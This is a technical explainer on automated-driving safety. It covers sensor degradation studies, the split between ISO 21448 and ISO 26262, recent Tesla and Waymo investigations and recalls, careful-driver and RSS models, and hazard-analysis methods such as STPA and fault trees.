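Lost range alone does not show how a vehicle will drive. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) measured this for Alpamayo R1, a neural network with ten billion parameters that plans a path from camera images and explains it briefly in writing. Both work for NVIDIA, which also published the driving clips they used.

They altered each of 1,996 recorded clips in eight ways, giving 15,968 runs: random noise at four strengths, darkening, brightening, and artificial fog at two densities. For each run, they measured the average distance between the model's planned path and the correct path, and compared it with the model's error on the unaltered images. Noise strength, σ, is the standard deviation of the random amounts added to the pixel values. They defined the noise tolerance as the highest tested σ at which the average error grew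 by less than 15%.

The tolerance for all the clips together was 50. The table gives the results by scenario. The last column covers only runs in which the model's explanation changed, and shows how many of them fell into the two highest of six bands of path deviation.

| Scenario | Clips | Error on clean images | Noise tolerance (σ) | Severe deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 2.9% |
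| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 11.8% |
| Edging right around an obstacle | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 | 13.6% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose that an ODD specify two figures for each scenario, the noise tolerance and the share of severe deviations, instead of a single limit for sensor noise. They argue that scenarios differ because traffic lights and crossing cars stand out even in a noisy image, whereas squeezing past a parked vehicle requires locating the lane boundary to within centimetres.

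The differences in tolerance are less certain than they appear in the table. On the clips with a scenario label, the average error at σ = 70 was 2.214 m, which exceeded the limit of 2.209 m by half a centimetre, so the overall tolerance is 50 rather than 70. When the researchers resampled the clips, the tolerance for stop signals reached 70 in only 56% of the resamples. The 15% rule also favours scenarios where the model was already inaccurate, since it allows an extra 37 cm of error at stop signals but only 20 cm in lane keeping. The tight limit for edging around an obstacle is based on only seven clips.

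The result on severity is better supported. Across all altered runs, not just those where the explanation changed, the published figures imply severe deviations in about 2.9% of stop-signal runs and 0.8% of lane-keeping runs. This makes sense because misjudging a signal affects whether the car stops at all, while a blurred lane line usually shifts its path only a little. The figures do not fit the researchers' remark that failures at intersections are rare but serious, because the explanation changed in 36% of intersection runs, compared with 26% of lane-keeping runs.

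The researchers altered the pixels digitally, in all cameras at once, rather than testing in real weather. They did not simulate what would have happened to the car afterwards. An engineer would still have to establish how much darkness or rain σ = 50 corresponds to before writing it into an ODD.

In the same set of runs, the planned path moved 5.3 times as far when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same. A car in fog could not use this as a warning sign, because the researchers could identify such a change only by comparing the output with the output for clean images, which the car would not have. They also cite DriveBench, a test of 12 vision-language models under 17 input conditions, in which models given degraded images relied more on prior knowledge from text than on what was in the picture. A plausible answer from such a model is therefore weak evidence that the camera view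 is good.

### Broken or blinded

ISO 26262 covers a camera whose electronics fail, while ISO 21448 covers a working camera blinded by low sun. The blinded camera is often the harder problem because it keeps delivering valid images at the normal rate and passes every electrical check. Only software that examines the content of the images can detect that they show almost nothing.

Some cases are close to the line between the two standards, as the definitions show when applied to particular situations.

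| Situation | Which standard applies |
|---|---|
| Ice covers a lidar window although the heater is running at full power | ISO 21448, because the heater meets its specification but is too weak for the weather |
| The same ice forms because the heater's wiring has broken | ISO 26262 for the heater, although the lidar itself works |
| Years of grit have scratched a lens cover | ISO 21448 if the specification never said how much wear the system must tolerate; otherwise arguable |
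| A knock in a car park has turned a camera by 1° | Arguable: no electronic part has failed, but an object 100 m away now appears 1.7 m to one side |
| Fog-detection software fails to recognise fog | ISO 21448 if its training data had too little fog; ISO 26262 if a programming error stopped it from running |

The iced window deprives the lidar of the same information in both cases, and a passenger would notice no difference. But a stronger heater solves the first case, while the second needs a circuit that detects broken wiring. A company that assigns the two standards to separate teams has to make sure that neither team assumes the other is handling the ice.

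### When one condition affects several sensors

Designers combine sensors so that one can make up for another's weakness, an approach known as sensor fusion. It works well when a condition affects only one sensor. Darkness weakens the camera but not the lidar, and low sun may blind a forward camera while the radar keeps tracking the car ahead.

Fog weakens the camera and the lidar at the same time. When the stationary car in the earlier example is 100 m away and visibility is also 100 m, the camera image retains 5% of the car's contrast and the lidar receives nothing usable. The radar may still return an echo, but it could come from a drain cover. If the software requires a second sensor to confirm an obstacle before braking hard, the vehicle may not brake until the lidar detects the car at 48 m. If any one sensor can trigger the brakes, the vehicle will stop for the car in time, but it will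 also stop for drain covers and clouds of spray.

Sensors can also share weaknesses unrelated to the physics of sensing. Several may sit in one roof housing that ices over, or depend on the same tank of washer fluid. The software that processes their data may have been trained mostly on clear days. For these reasons, an engineer cannot multiply the sensors' separate failure rates to calculate how often they will all fail at once.

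### Countermeasures and their costs

Better sensing is the most direct remedy. Heaters, wipers and washer jets keep lenses and sensor windows clear, and an additional radar supplies measurements that fog barely affects. This equipment costs money, uses energy and adds parts that can break. It also cannot fully restore the signal lost in the air, as the small gain from a stronger laser shows.

Self-diagnosis means the system estimates the quality of its own measurements, for example from falling contrast or a lack of distant lidar returns. Designers have to choose how far quality can drop before the system reacts. If it reacts to every light haze, drivers learn to ignore the warnings, and a driverless car keeps braking unnecessarily. But there may be no time left to act if it waits until the view is very poor.

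Driving more slowly makes up for lost sensor range but lengthens journeys. It can also create a new danger on a motorway, where a car doing a prudent 58 km/h in fog may have drivers behind it going much faster than they should.

A developer can instead narrow the ODD to exclude dense fog or snow. Passengers then lose the service in bad weather, when they may most want it.

Handing control to a person takes time. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 100 km/h travels 278 m before the driver is in control. If fog cuts visibility to 100 m, the system must ask the driver to take over well before the car reaches the fog. Otherwise, it must drive through conditions it cannot handle until the driver responds.

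A level 4 vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition instead, and fog makes that difficult. Stopping in a live lane risks a collision from behind, but reaching the hard shoulder requires sensors whose view the fog has just blocked. Designers therefore need to include enough reserve sensing for one last manoeuvre, and pay for it even if the vehicle almost never uses it.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

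The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether self-diagnosis and handover work in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, the version in customers' cars only assists the driver, who must watch the road at all times. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when the camera view is degraded.

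NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. When it closed this stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, warned the driver only immediately before impact, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

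Two insufficiencies, as ISO 21448 uses the term, occur together here. Glare or dust prevents the cameras from detecting the vehicle ahead, and the monitoring software does not detect the glare or dust. The driver is the remaining safeguard, but without a warning, the driver may assume that the system can still detect what is on the road. An attentive driver could notice the fog without an alert, so the system's limits do not fully explain these crashes.

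Tesla began work on an update to the monitoring software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed.

The evidence supports the conclusion that the monitoring can fail in ordinary conditions and can warn the driver too late to react. Nine crashes do not yield a crash rate, and they cannot establish whether FSD does worse in fog than human drivers. The true number of crashes may be higher, since NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

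NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage of investigation that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimated that the case covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The regulator then sent Tesla a long list of questions on 2 July, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. By early December 2026, there was no news of a recall or of the case being closed.

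Several of NHTSA's questions concern the timing of a handover: how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, how soon an alert follows, and how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

NHTSA also requires Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any resulting increase in missed detections. It asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A quieter alert annoys drivers less, but someone looking out at a bright, hazy road could easily miss it.

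NHTSA also asks about Tesla's public statements, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when fog sets in. Another request covers an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

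### Waymo's flooded road

Waymo's recall after the San Antonio flood shows that a vehicle can detect a dangerous condition and still respond badly. An empty Waymo robotaxi entered the water on 20 April 2026. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, and nobody was hurt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation ADS. Waymo states in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the vehicle was on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The table puts this account into the causal model of ISO 21448.

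| Link | The San Antonio flood |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Impassable water covers a lane of a 40 mph road |
| Functional insufficiency | The software may slow down for such water without stopping |
| Output insufficiency | The planning software produces a slow path through the water |
| Hazardous behaviour | The vehicle drives into the flood |
| Hazard | The vehicle loses control in the water |
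| Hazardous event | The loss of control happens where the flow can carry the vehicle away |
| Harm | None, because the vehicle was empty; a passenger could have drowned |

The field for the cause of the defect is blank in the filing, so the second and third rows are partly inference. Still, the account suggests a fault in the decision rather than the sensing. Cameras and lidar cannot easily measure the depth of muddy water, and the vehicle may not have had a reliable estimate. But the software had classed the water as potentially impassable, and a rule to stop whenever that happens would have kept the vehicle out. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* reports that the software had no condition requiring a stop for water, a claim that does not appear in the filing.

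If Waymo's engineers never specified a stop for such water, the specification was incomplete. If they did, but the software could not reliably determine when to apply the rule, the failure was a performance insufficiency. Stopping for all standing water would be too cautious, because a vehicle that stops for every puddle on a 40 mph road risks being hit from behind.

The recall applied to vehicles whether or not anything in them had broken. Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. "Defect" in US recall law therefore includes weaknesses that ISO 21448 separates from faults.

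Waymo narrowed the ODD through weather-related controls and changes to its maps. It could do this on the day of the incident because it owns the whole fleet. The filing calls these restrictions "additional", which suggests that Waymo already had some in place and that its engineers had already considered flooding. Waymo was still developing the final remedy on 11 May, when NHTSA, in its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), requested an amended report describing the remedy.

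Despite the restrictions, another empty Waymo vehicle got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the vehicle reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any of the flash flood alerts that Waymo monitors to plan its operations. More than two inches of rain fell that afternoon, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Waymo told the newspaper that one vehicle had to be recovered and that "a handful" of others were held up for a time.

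The interim measure in the filing changed where and when the vehicles drove, not how they responded to water, so The Next Web is a little unfair in describing this as the failure of a software patch. The measure could work only if Waymo knew about the flood risk before a vehicle arrived, and in Atlanta the water rose faster than the official warnings came. The vehicles therefore still needed a safe response to the water.

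Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had already been suspended since late April, so the pauses affected five of the 11 US cities where Waymo had been running paid rides. Atlanta's service resumed later in May. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that a pause was right in the short term, but that robotaxis must eventually work in bad weather because the rest of the world has to. He expects Waymo to need more data from such conditions, probably gathered with a human supervising or driving, since a fleet parked during heavy rain can't collect it.

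## How do engineers allow for unusual behaviour on the road?

Other people also create situations that an ADS may handle badly. For example, a car might cut in sharply, someone might drive up a motorway slip road the wrong way, or a police officer might wave traffic through a red light. The sensors often detect everyone involved, but the system may have no suitable rule for responding to them. ISO 21448 calls the lack of such a rule an insufficiency of specification.

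| Behaviour | What the sensors can usually detect | What the specification has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt cut-in | The other car's position and speed | How early to treat a drift as a cut-in, and how hard to brake |
| Wrong-way driver | A vehicle approaching in the same lane | Where to go if braking will not prevent a crash |
| Pedestrian on a motorway | A person on the hard shoulder | Whether to slow down for someone who may step out |
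| Local custom | A flash of headlights | Whether it means "go ahead" or "I'm not stopping" |
| Police hand signal | An officer with a raised arm | Whose signals override a traffic light, and for how long |
| Improvised closure | Cones, flares or a patrol car | Which lanes are closed when the layout matches no manual |
| Misuse by the vehicle's own user | A sleeping driver or an open door | When to warn, when to stop and where |

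In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would enter the car's path.

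Specification and sensing problems can overlap. An officer's gesture is hard for perception software to recognise at night, whatever rule the vehicle then applies.

### What counts as foreseeable

No specification can cover everything a person might do on a road, so standards require engineers to allow only for what is reasonably foreseeable. The ISO 26262 vocabulary defines this as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. UN Regulation 157 prohibits level 3 lane-keeping systems on motorways from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

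As with edge cases, the important figure is how often unusual behaviour occurs across a whole fleet. If a car meets a wrong-way driver once in 10 million km, a fleet that covers 1.5 billion km a year will meet about 150 annually, so its manufacturer can hardly call wrong-way driving unforeseeable.

ISO 34502 (2022), a standard for scenario-based safety evaluation on motorways, sets a more exact limit on which behaviour to test when engineers can describe a manoeuvre with numbers. For cut-ins, they record real traffic, measure the gap, speed difference and sideways speed each time, and test the range of values that occur with more than a chosen probability. Choosing that probability is a judgement. If 100,000 cars each experience ten cut-ins a day, a threshold of one in 100,000 leaves ten cut-ins a day outside the tested range.

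Recordings of traffic are less useful for behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. Ordinary traffic data contain thousands of cut-ins but perhaps no police officer directing cars around a burst water main. To identify such unusual behaviour, engineers depend on earlier incidents and on people who know the roads, such as police officers and highway crews. Once a company's own vehicles have encountered a behaviour, the company can no longer call it unforeseeable.

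Engineers also have to allow for the behaviour of the car's own driver. A level 3 driver may well fall asleep, so Regulation 157 requires the system to monitor whether the driver is available and to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over.

### The competent and careful driver

Some foreseeable collisions are impossible to avoid. To identify these, ISO 34502 and Regulation 157 use a model of a competent and careful human driver. The ADS must avoid any collision that the model driver would avoid. Any others count as unpreventable, and the ADS is expected only to reduce the harm.

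The driver model in Regulation 157 has few parameters. The driver ignores another car's ordinary wandering until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², on a dry road. The driver never steers around the danger.

The earlier cut-in, with the cars travelling at 120 and 80 km/h and closing at 11.1 m/s, shows how the model works on a dry road. If the slower car holds its speed, the model driver runs out of following distance before slowing to match it.

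| Phase | Duration | Gap used |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | 0.40 s | 4.44 m |
| Moving to the brake | 0.75 s | 8.33 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 6.21 m |
| Full braking | 1.16 s | 5.14 m |
| Total | 2.91 s | about 24.1 m |

If the gap is 25 m when the other car passes the 0.375 m threshold, the model driver misses that car by less than a metre, so the collision counts as preventable and an ADS that crashes here fails. If the gap is 20 m, the model driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 28.5 km/h, so the collision counts as unpreventable.

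Small changes to the parameters move this boundary. If the model driver took 1 second instead of 0.75 to reach the brake, the necessary gap would grow by 2.8 m, and the 25 m cut-in would become unpreventable as well. The reaction time in the model therefore partly determines which crashes a manufacturer is held responsible for.

Regulation 157 also sets a simpler minimum for cut-ins. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed v, is greater than

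v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm past the lane marking. At 11.1 m/s this comes to 1.28 seconds, or 14.2 m. The rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by another 8 m. The system therefore has to cope with a gap of about 22 m when the movement becomes visible, slightly less than the model driver needs, although the two rules start the clock at different points.

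A careful driver would often slow down before another car leaves its lane, for example on seeing it catching up with a slow lorry. The regulation offers a second model that is closer to this behaviour because it brakes gently at an earlier stage.

### Rules that assume limits on others

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) begins with what other road users can be assumed not to do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance behind another vehicle:

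d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car is assumed never to brake harder than b_max. If both assumptions hold, the rear car cannot hit the front one.

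RSS does not fix the values of its parameters. With ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², two cars at 100 km/h must be at least 35 m apart. In the cut-in, with the automated car at 120 km/h and the other car at 80 km/h, the safe distance is 84 m, so a driver who pulls in 20 m ahead has created the danger. The automated car must then brake at 6 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. If the other car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks by 18 m and the automated car avoids a crash that is unpreventable under the human model. The RSS requirement is stricter than the human model here only because the example assumes a faster response.

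The RSS guarantee holds only while all road users stay within the assumed bounds. If the car in front, 35 m ahead at 100 km/h, brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed maximum of 8, the automated car hits it at about 39 km/h in the worst case that the formula allows for. The automated car would still stop in time if it braked at 8 m/s² itself, so a modest breach may do no harm. But if the front car runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the automated car hits it at about 80 km/h even when braking at 8 m/s². Under RSS, the automated car would not be responsible for this crash, but its passengers could still be hurt.

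Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) calculates a safe distance for vehicles approaching head-on by assuming that both will brake. If a wrong-way driver is drunk and does not brake, they can still hit an automated car that has stopped in its own lane. A separate RSS rule requires the automated car to evade the collision if it can do so without causing another.

Engineers could assume worse behaviour, but the automated car would then have to drive more cautiously. To allow for a car in front that stops instantly, it would have to follow 83 m behind at 100 km/h, and on a busy motorway other drivers would keep pulling into the gap. The standard IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the kinds of assumption that such safety models need, including how hard others may brake or accelerate, but developers and regulators still have to choose the values.

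### What a human benchmark misses

Critics of the careful-driver model object that it allows crashes a machine could avoid. An ADS that starts to brake after 0.5 seconds, with the same brakes as the model driver, needs 16.9 m for the cut-in above, so a 20 m gap would leave it about 3 m to spare. A slower system could hit the other car, and the collision would still count as unpreventable under the benchmark.

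The benchmark can also miss errors that people do not make. The model describes how quickly drivers react to a danger they have understood, and does not cover software that discards a pedestrian's position from two seconds ago because it has reclassified her.

Defenders can reply that the model is a minimum, and that it gives test engineers a definite result, which "as safe as technically possible" would not. Regulation 157 also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, and ISO 34502 has engineers test perception and vehicle control as well as responses to traffic. These points answer the first complaint if regulators enforce Regulation 157's wider duty. They only partly answer the second, because a system can avoid collisions while behaving in a way that no careful driver would.

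### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into construction zones in 2026. In Phoenix, one drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April, and several more did so in five further events on 19 April. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall the 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation automated driving system that could drive on freeways without a human driver (NHTSA, 2026).

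Waymo gives two reasons in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. The second reason is a matter of specification, since somebody has to decide how entering a closed lane ranks against, for example, passing close to a slow lorry. The gap between two cones may be wide enough for a car, so a planner that only avoids collisions could drive through it.

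After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the vehicles' awareness of closures, but the May events followed. It restricted freeway driving again and told Quartz (2026) that it had done so voluntarily and notified regulators proactively. The June software update recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the vehicle when it detected that it might be in one. All vehicles capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June. Public freeway rides began returning on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

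The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

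Waymo then stopped all its freeway rides, which it had offered in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November it filed recall 26E086 over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. It attributed the events to unusual circumstances, reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

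Eleven events in 40 days are hard to reconcile with Waymo's description of them as "largely isolated incidents", which Potter quotes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The events show that the June remedy was incomplete, but without knowing how many closures the vehicles passed correctly, we cannot tell whether it had reduced the problem. The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because people work on foot in these lanes and rely on the cones to keep traffic out.

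### A roadblock without cones

The DMV also cited an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo vehicle tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, usually so others can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo vehicle briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

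One possible reason is that the June remedy, as worded, improved the response to emergency vehicles when the ADS detects that it may be in a construction zone, and a traffic break has no cones or construction signs. Waymo has not confirmed this. Flashing lights are also ambiguous, since they usually mean that drivers should let the police car through, but in a traffic break they mean that drivers should stay behind it.

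In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break after moving to California, but still slowing down and staying behind the police. A general rule against overtaking a police car that is blocking the road would make a robotaxi do the same, without a separate rule for traffic breaks. Engineers would still have to define "blocking" so that the robotaxi does not stop behind every patrol car parked on the shoulder.

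Before it reopens the freeways, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's vehicles can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not given a date for the reopening.

### When the officer is out of sight

Waymo's other November recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo vehicle followed an officer's directions at an intersection, the officer was then temporarily hidden from view, and a collision followed. The recalled vehicles stop for an officer's signal but may not remain stopped, according to a summary of NHTSA's notice by the Chinese outlet 界面 (Jiemian), *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). This recall also covers 4,488 vehicles, those with software that predates a 17 September update. Waymo had finished installing the update by 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

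No sensor on the car can detect an officer through a passing lorry, so the remedy has to include a rule for how long the officer's instruction to stop remains in force. If it expires once the officer disappears from view, the car can enter the junction on an ordinary green light. The car may wait long after the officer has left if the instruction never expires. A workable rule might keep the car stopped until the officer waves it on or a remote assistant confirms that nobody is directing traffic any more. The school-bus recall of December 2025 involved a similar lapse. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes vehicles that stopped for a bus and set off again too early.

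The specification also has to define whose signals the car should obey. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. A car that obeys only uniformed police will ignore road workers and passers-by directing traffic after a crash, but a car that obeys everyone is easy to misdirect. One option is to stop for anybody's signal but pass a red light only for a recognised official. Pranksters could then delay the car but could not send it into cross traffic.

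Regulators can reduce the number of unusual situations the software has to handle. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let officials declare a temporary zone around an incident, which automated vehicles must leave and may not enter. This suits a wildfire or a large crash, where there is time to draw a boundary and send it to the companies. There isn't time when traffic lights fail and an officer steps into the junction, so the first robotaxi to arrive has to interpret the officer's raised hand itself.

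## How are edge cases found by analysis?

Engineers can find many triggering conditions by analysis, before they have a vehicle to test. Clause 7 of ISO 21448 covers this search, and the standard recommends a long list of methods for it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) treats ten of them as relevant to one component, the software that plans a vehicle's path.

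A motorway lane change by a level 3 system shows how the main methods work. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) analysed this function for the US Department of Transportation in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*. They described a typical system rather than a real product. It has a camera behind the windscreen, radars around the car, satellite positioning and a map, but no lidar. To change lanes, it checks that the next lane has enough free space, signals, and steers across at constant speed.

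### Forwards from a weakness, backwards from a danger

An analyst can start from a known weakness and look for conditions that would expose it. For example, a film of water on a radar antenna can block the signal. Heavy rain, wet snow or the spray behind a lorry could leave such a film. The analyst then follows the effect through the system. The radar misses a car in the next lane, the software treats the space as free, and the vehicle steers into it.

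The analyst can also start from the dangerous behaviour and work back to its causes. If the vehicle moves into an occupied lane, the sensors may have missed the other car, the software may have assigned that car to the wrong lane, or the car may have arrived just after the check. The analyst then looks for what could cause each of these. A sharp bend or a second set of lane markings could explain why the software got the lane wrong.

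Analysts who work forwards from a list of sensor and software limits will miss any weakness that isn't on the list. Working backwards from unsafe manoeuvres can reveal such a weakness, but only if somebody has thought of the manoeuvre it causes. Becker and colleagues therefore did both, starting with the forward analysis.

### Guide words and unsafe commands

Guide words make this search depend less on inspiration. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, analysts combine each property of a design with words such as "no", "more" or "reverse", and consider what would follow. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, applies similar words to commands. It assumes that accidents come from inadequate control, which can happen even when every part works.

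The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, actuators and sensors, and examine every command that passes between them. Standard STPA has four guide words or pairs of guide words. The table shows them applied to the command to change lanes.

| Guide word | Unsafe command | Condition that could cause it |
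|---|---|---|
| Not given | The vehicle stays in a lane that is blocked ahead | Radar reflections create a false object in the free lane |
| Wrongly given | The vehicle starts to move across while a motorcycle is alongside | The motorcycle's thin profile returns little radar signal |
| Too early or too late | The vehicle starts so late that it ends up between lanes, close behind the car in front | Spray delays the detection of free space |
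| Too long or too short | The vehicle stops steering before it is fully in the new lane | The markings become hard to see where asphalt gives way to concrete |

Whether a command is unsafe depends on the traffic around the vehicle. Becker and colleagues distinguished four states of the target lane: clear, or with another vehicle alongside, slightly ahead or slightly behind. The vehicle's own lane could be clear or blocked ahead. These states combine into eight situations, and each was checked against an extended set of six guide words, so one command required 48 checks. A logic-simplifying algorithm then merged the results into fewer statements.

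The analysis of the lane-change system also treated the driver as a controller. For example, a driver who brakes during a lane change may leave the car between lanes. Possible causes were identified using guide words from an annex to the 2019 version of ISO 21448, such as "false recognition" and "slip/mistake". A driver might mistake another system's warning for one from the lane-change system, or switch the lane-change system off by reflex.

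STPA can produce many scenarios from a single hazard. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2023), Graubohm, Loba and colleagues applied it to the hazard of a level 4 vehicle getting too close to a pedestrian. They considered two behaviours, failing to stop for someone in the vehicle's lane and veering out of the lane towards someone nearby. From these they derived 12 unsafe commands and 103 scenarios leading to harm. They set 48 scenarios aside, mainly because the causes were hardware or communication faults, and linked the other 55 to 18 triggering conditions. Some conditions could explain more than 40 scenarios each.

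They mainly warn about the step from one hazard to two behaviours, because analysts who forget a behaviour will never look for its causes. A vehicle that stops for a pedestrian and then pulls away too early fits neither description well. Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall involved a similar early departure.

Graubohm and colleagues also deny that STPA identifies hazards, since analysts must write them down at the start. They name the motorway study among the publications that suggest otherwise. Becker and colleagues did derive their hazards from unsafe commands, so STPA can at least help analysts identify hazards. But the hazards of a lane change are fairly obvious, so the example is weak evidence of how STPA would perform on an unfamiliar function.

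### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to its causes through "and" and "or" gates. Suppose the event is a lane change into a space occupied by a motorcycle. If the motorcycle is ahead, both the camera and the radar can detect it, and an "and" gate shows that both must miss it. If it is coming up from behind, only the radar can detect it, because the system in the motorway study has no rear-facing camera. A miss by the radar is then enough to cause the event. Drawing the tree lets an engineer find this missing safeguard before buying any sensors.

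Fault trees can also combine probabilities, but Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, notes that they generally assume independent causes. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss a motorcycle ahead in 1 of every 1,000 lane changes. Multiplying these rates suggests that both miss it in one lane change in a million. But if half of each sensor's misses happen in heavy rain, and it rains heavily during 1% of lane changes, each sensor misses the motorcycle in 5% of lane changes in heavy rain. Both then miss it in about 25 of every million lane changes overall, even if their errors are otherwise unrelated. Engineers can add rain to the tree as a shared cause, but only if they have identified it.

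### What the motorway study produced

Becker and colleagues identified four hazards. The vehicle could leave its lane or the road, move into an occupied space, stop partway between lanes, or interfere with a more important safety system such as emergency braking. They then listed 81 "triggering events", the 2019 term for triggering conditions. Of these, 59 concerned the system's technical limits and 22 concerned the driver and the controls.

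| Source | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 10 | Something covers the lane markings |
| Radar | 6 | Water on the antenna blocks the signal |
| Positioning and maps | 4 | The map is out of date |
| Perception and planning software | 35 | The software takes skid marks for lane lines |
| Whole system | 4 | Conditions worsen suddenly, and the vehicle reaches the limit of its ODD early |
| Controls and driver monitoring | 12 | A passenger switches the screen to music and hides the controls |
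| Driver error | 10 | The driver tries to use the system outside its ODD |

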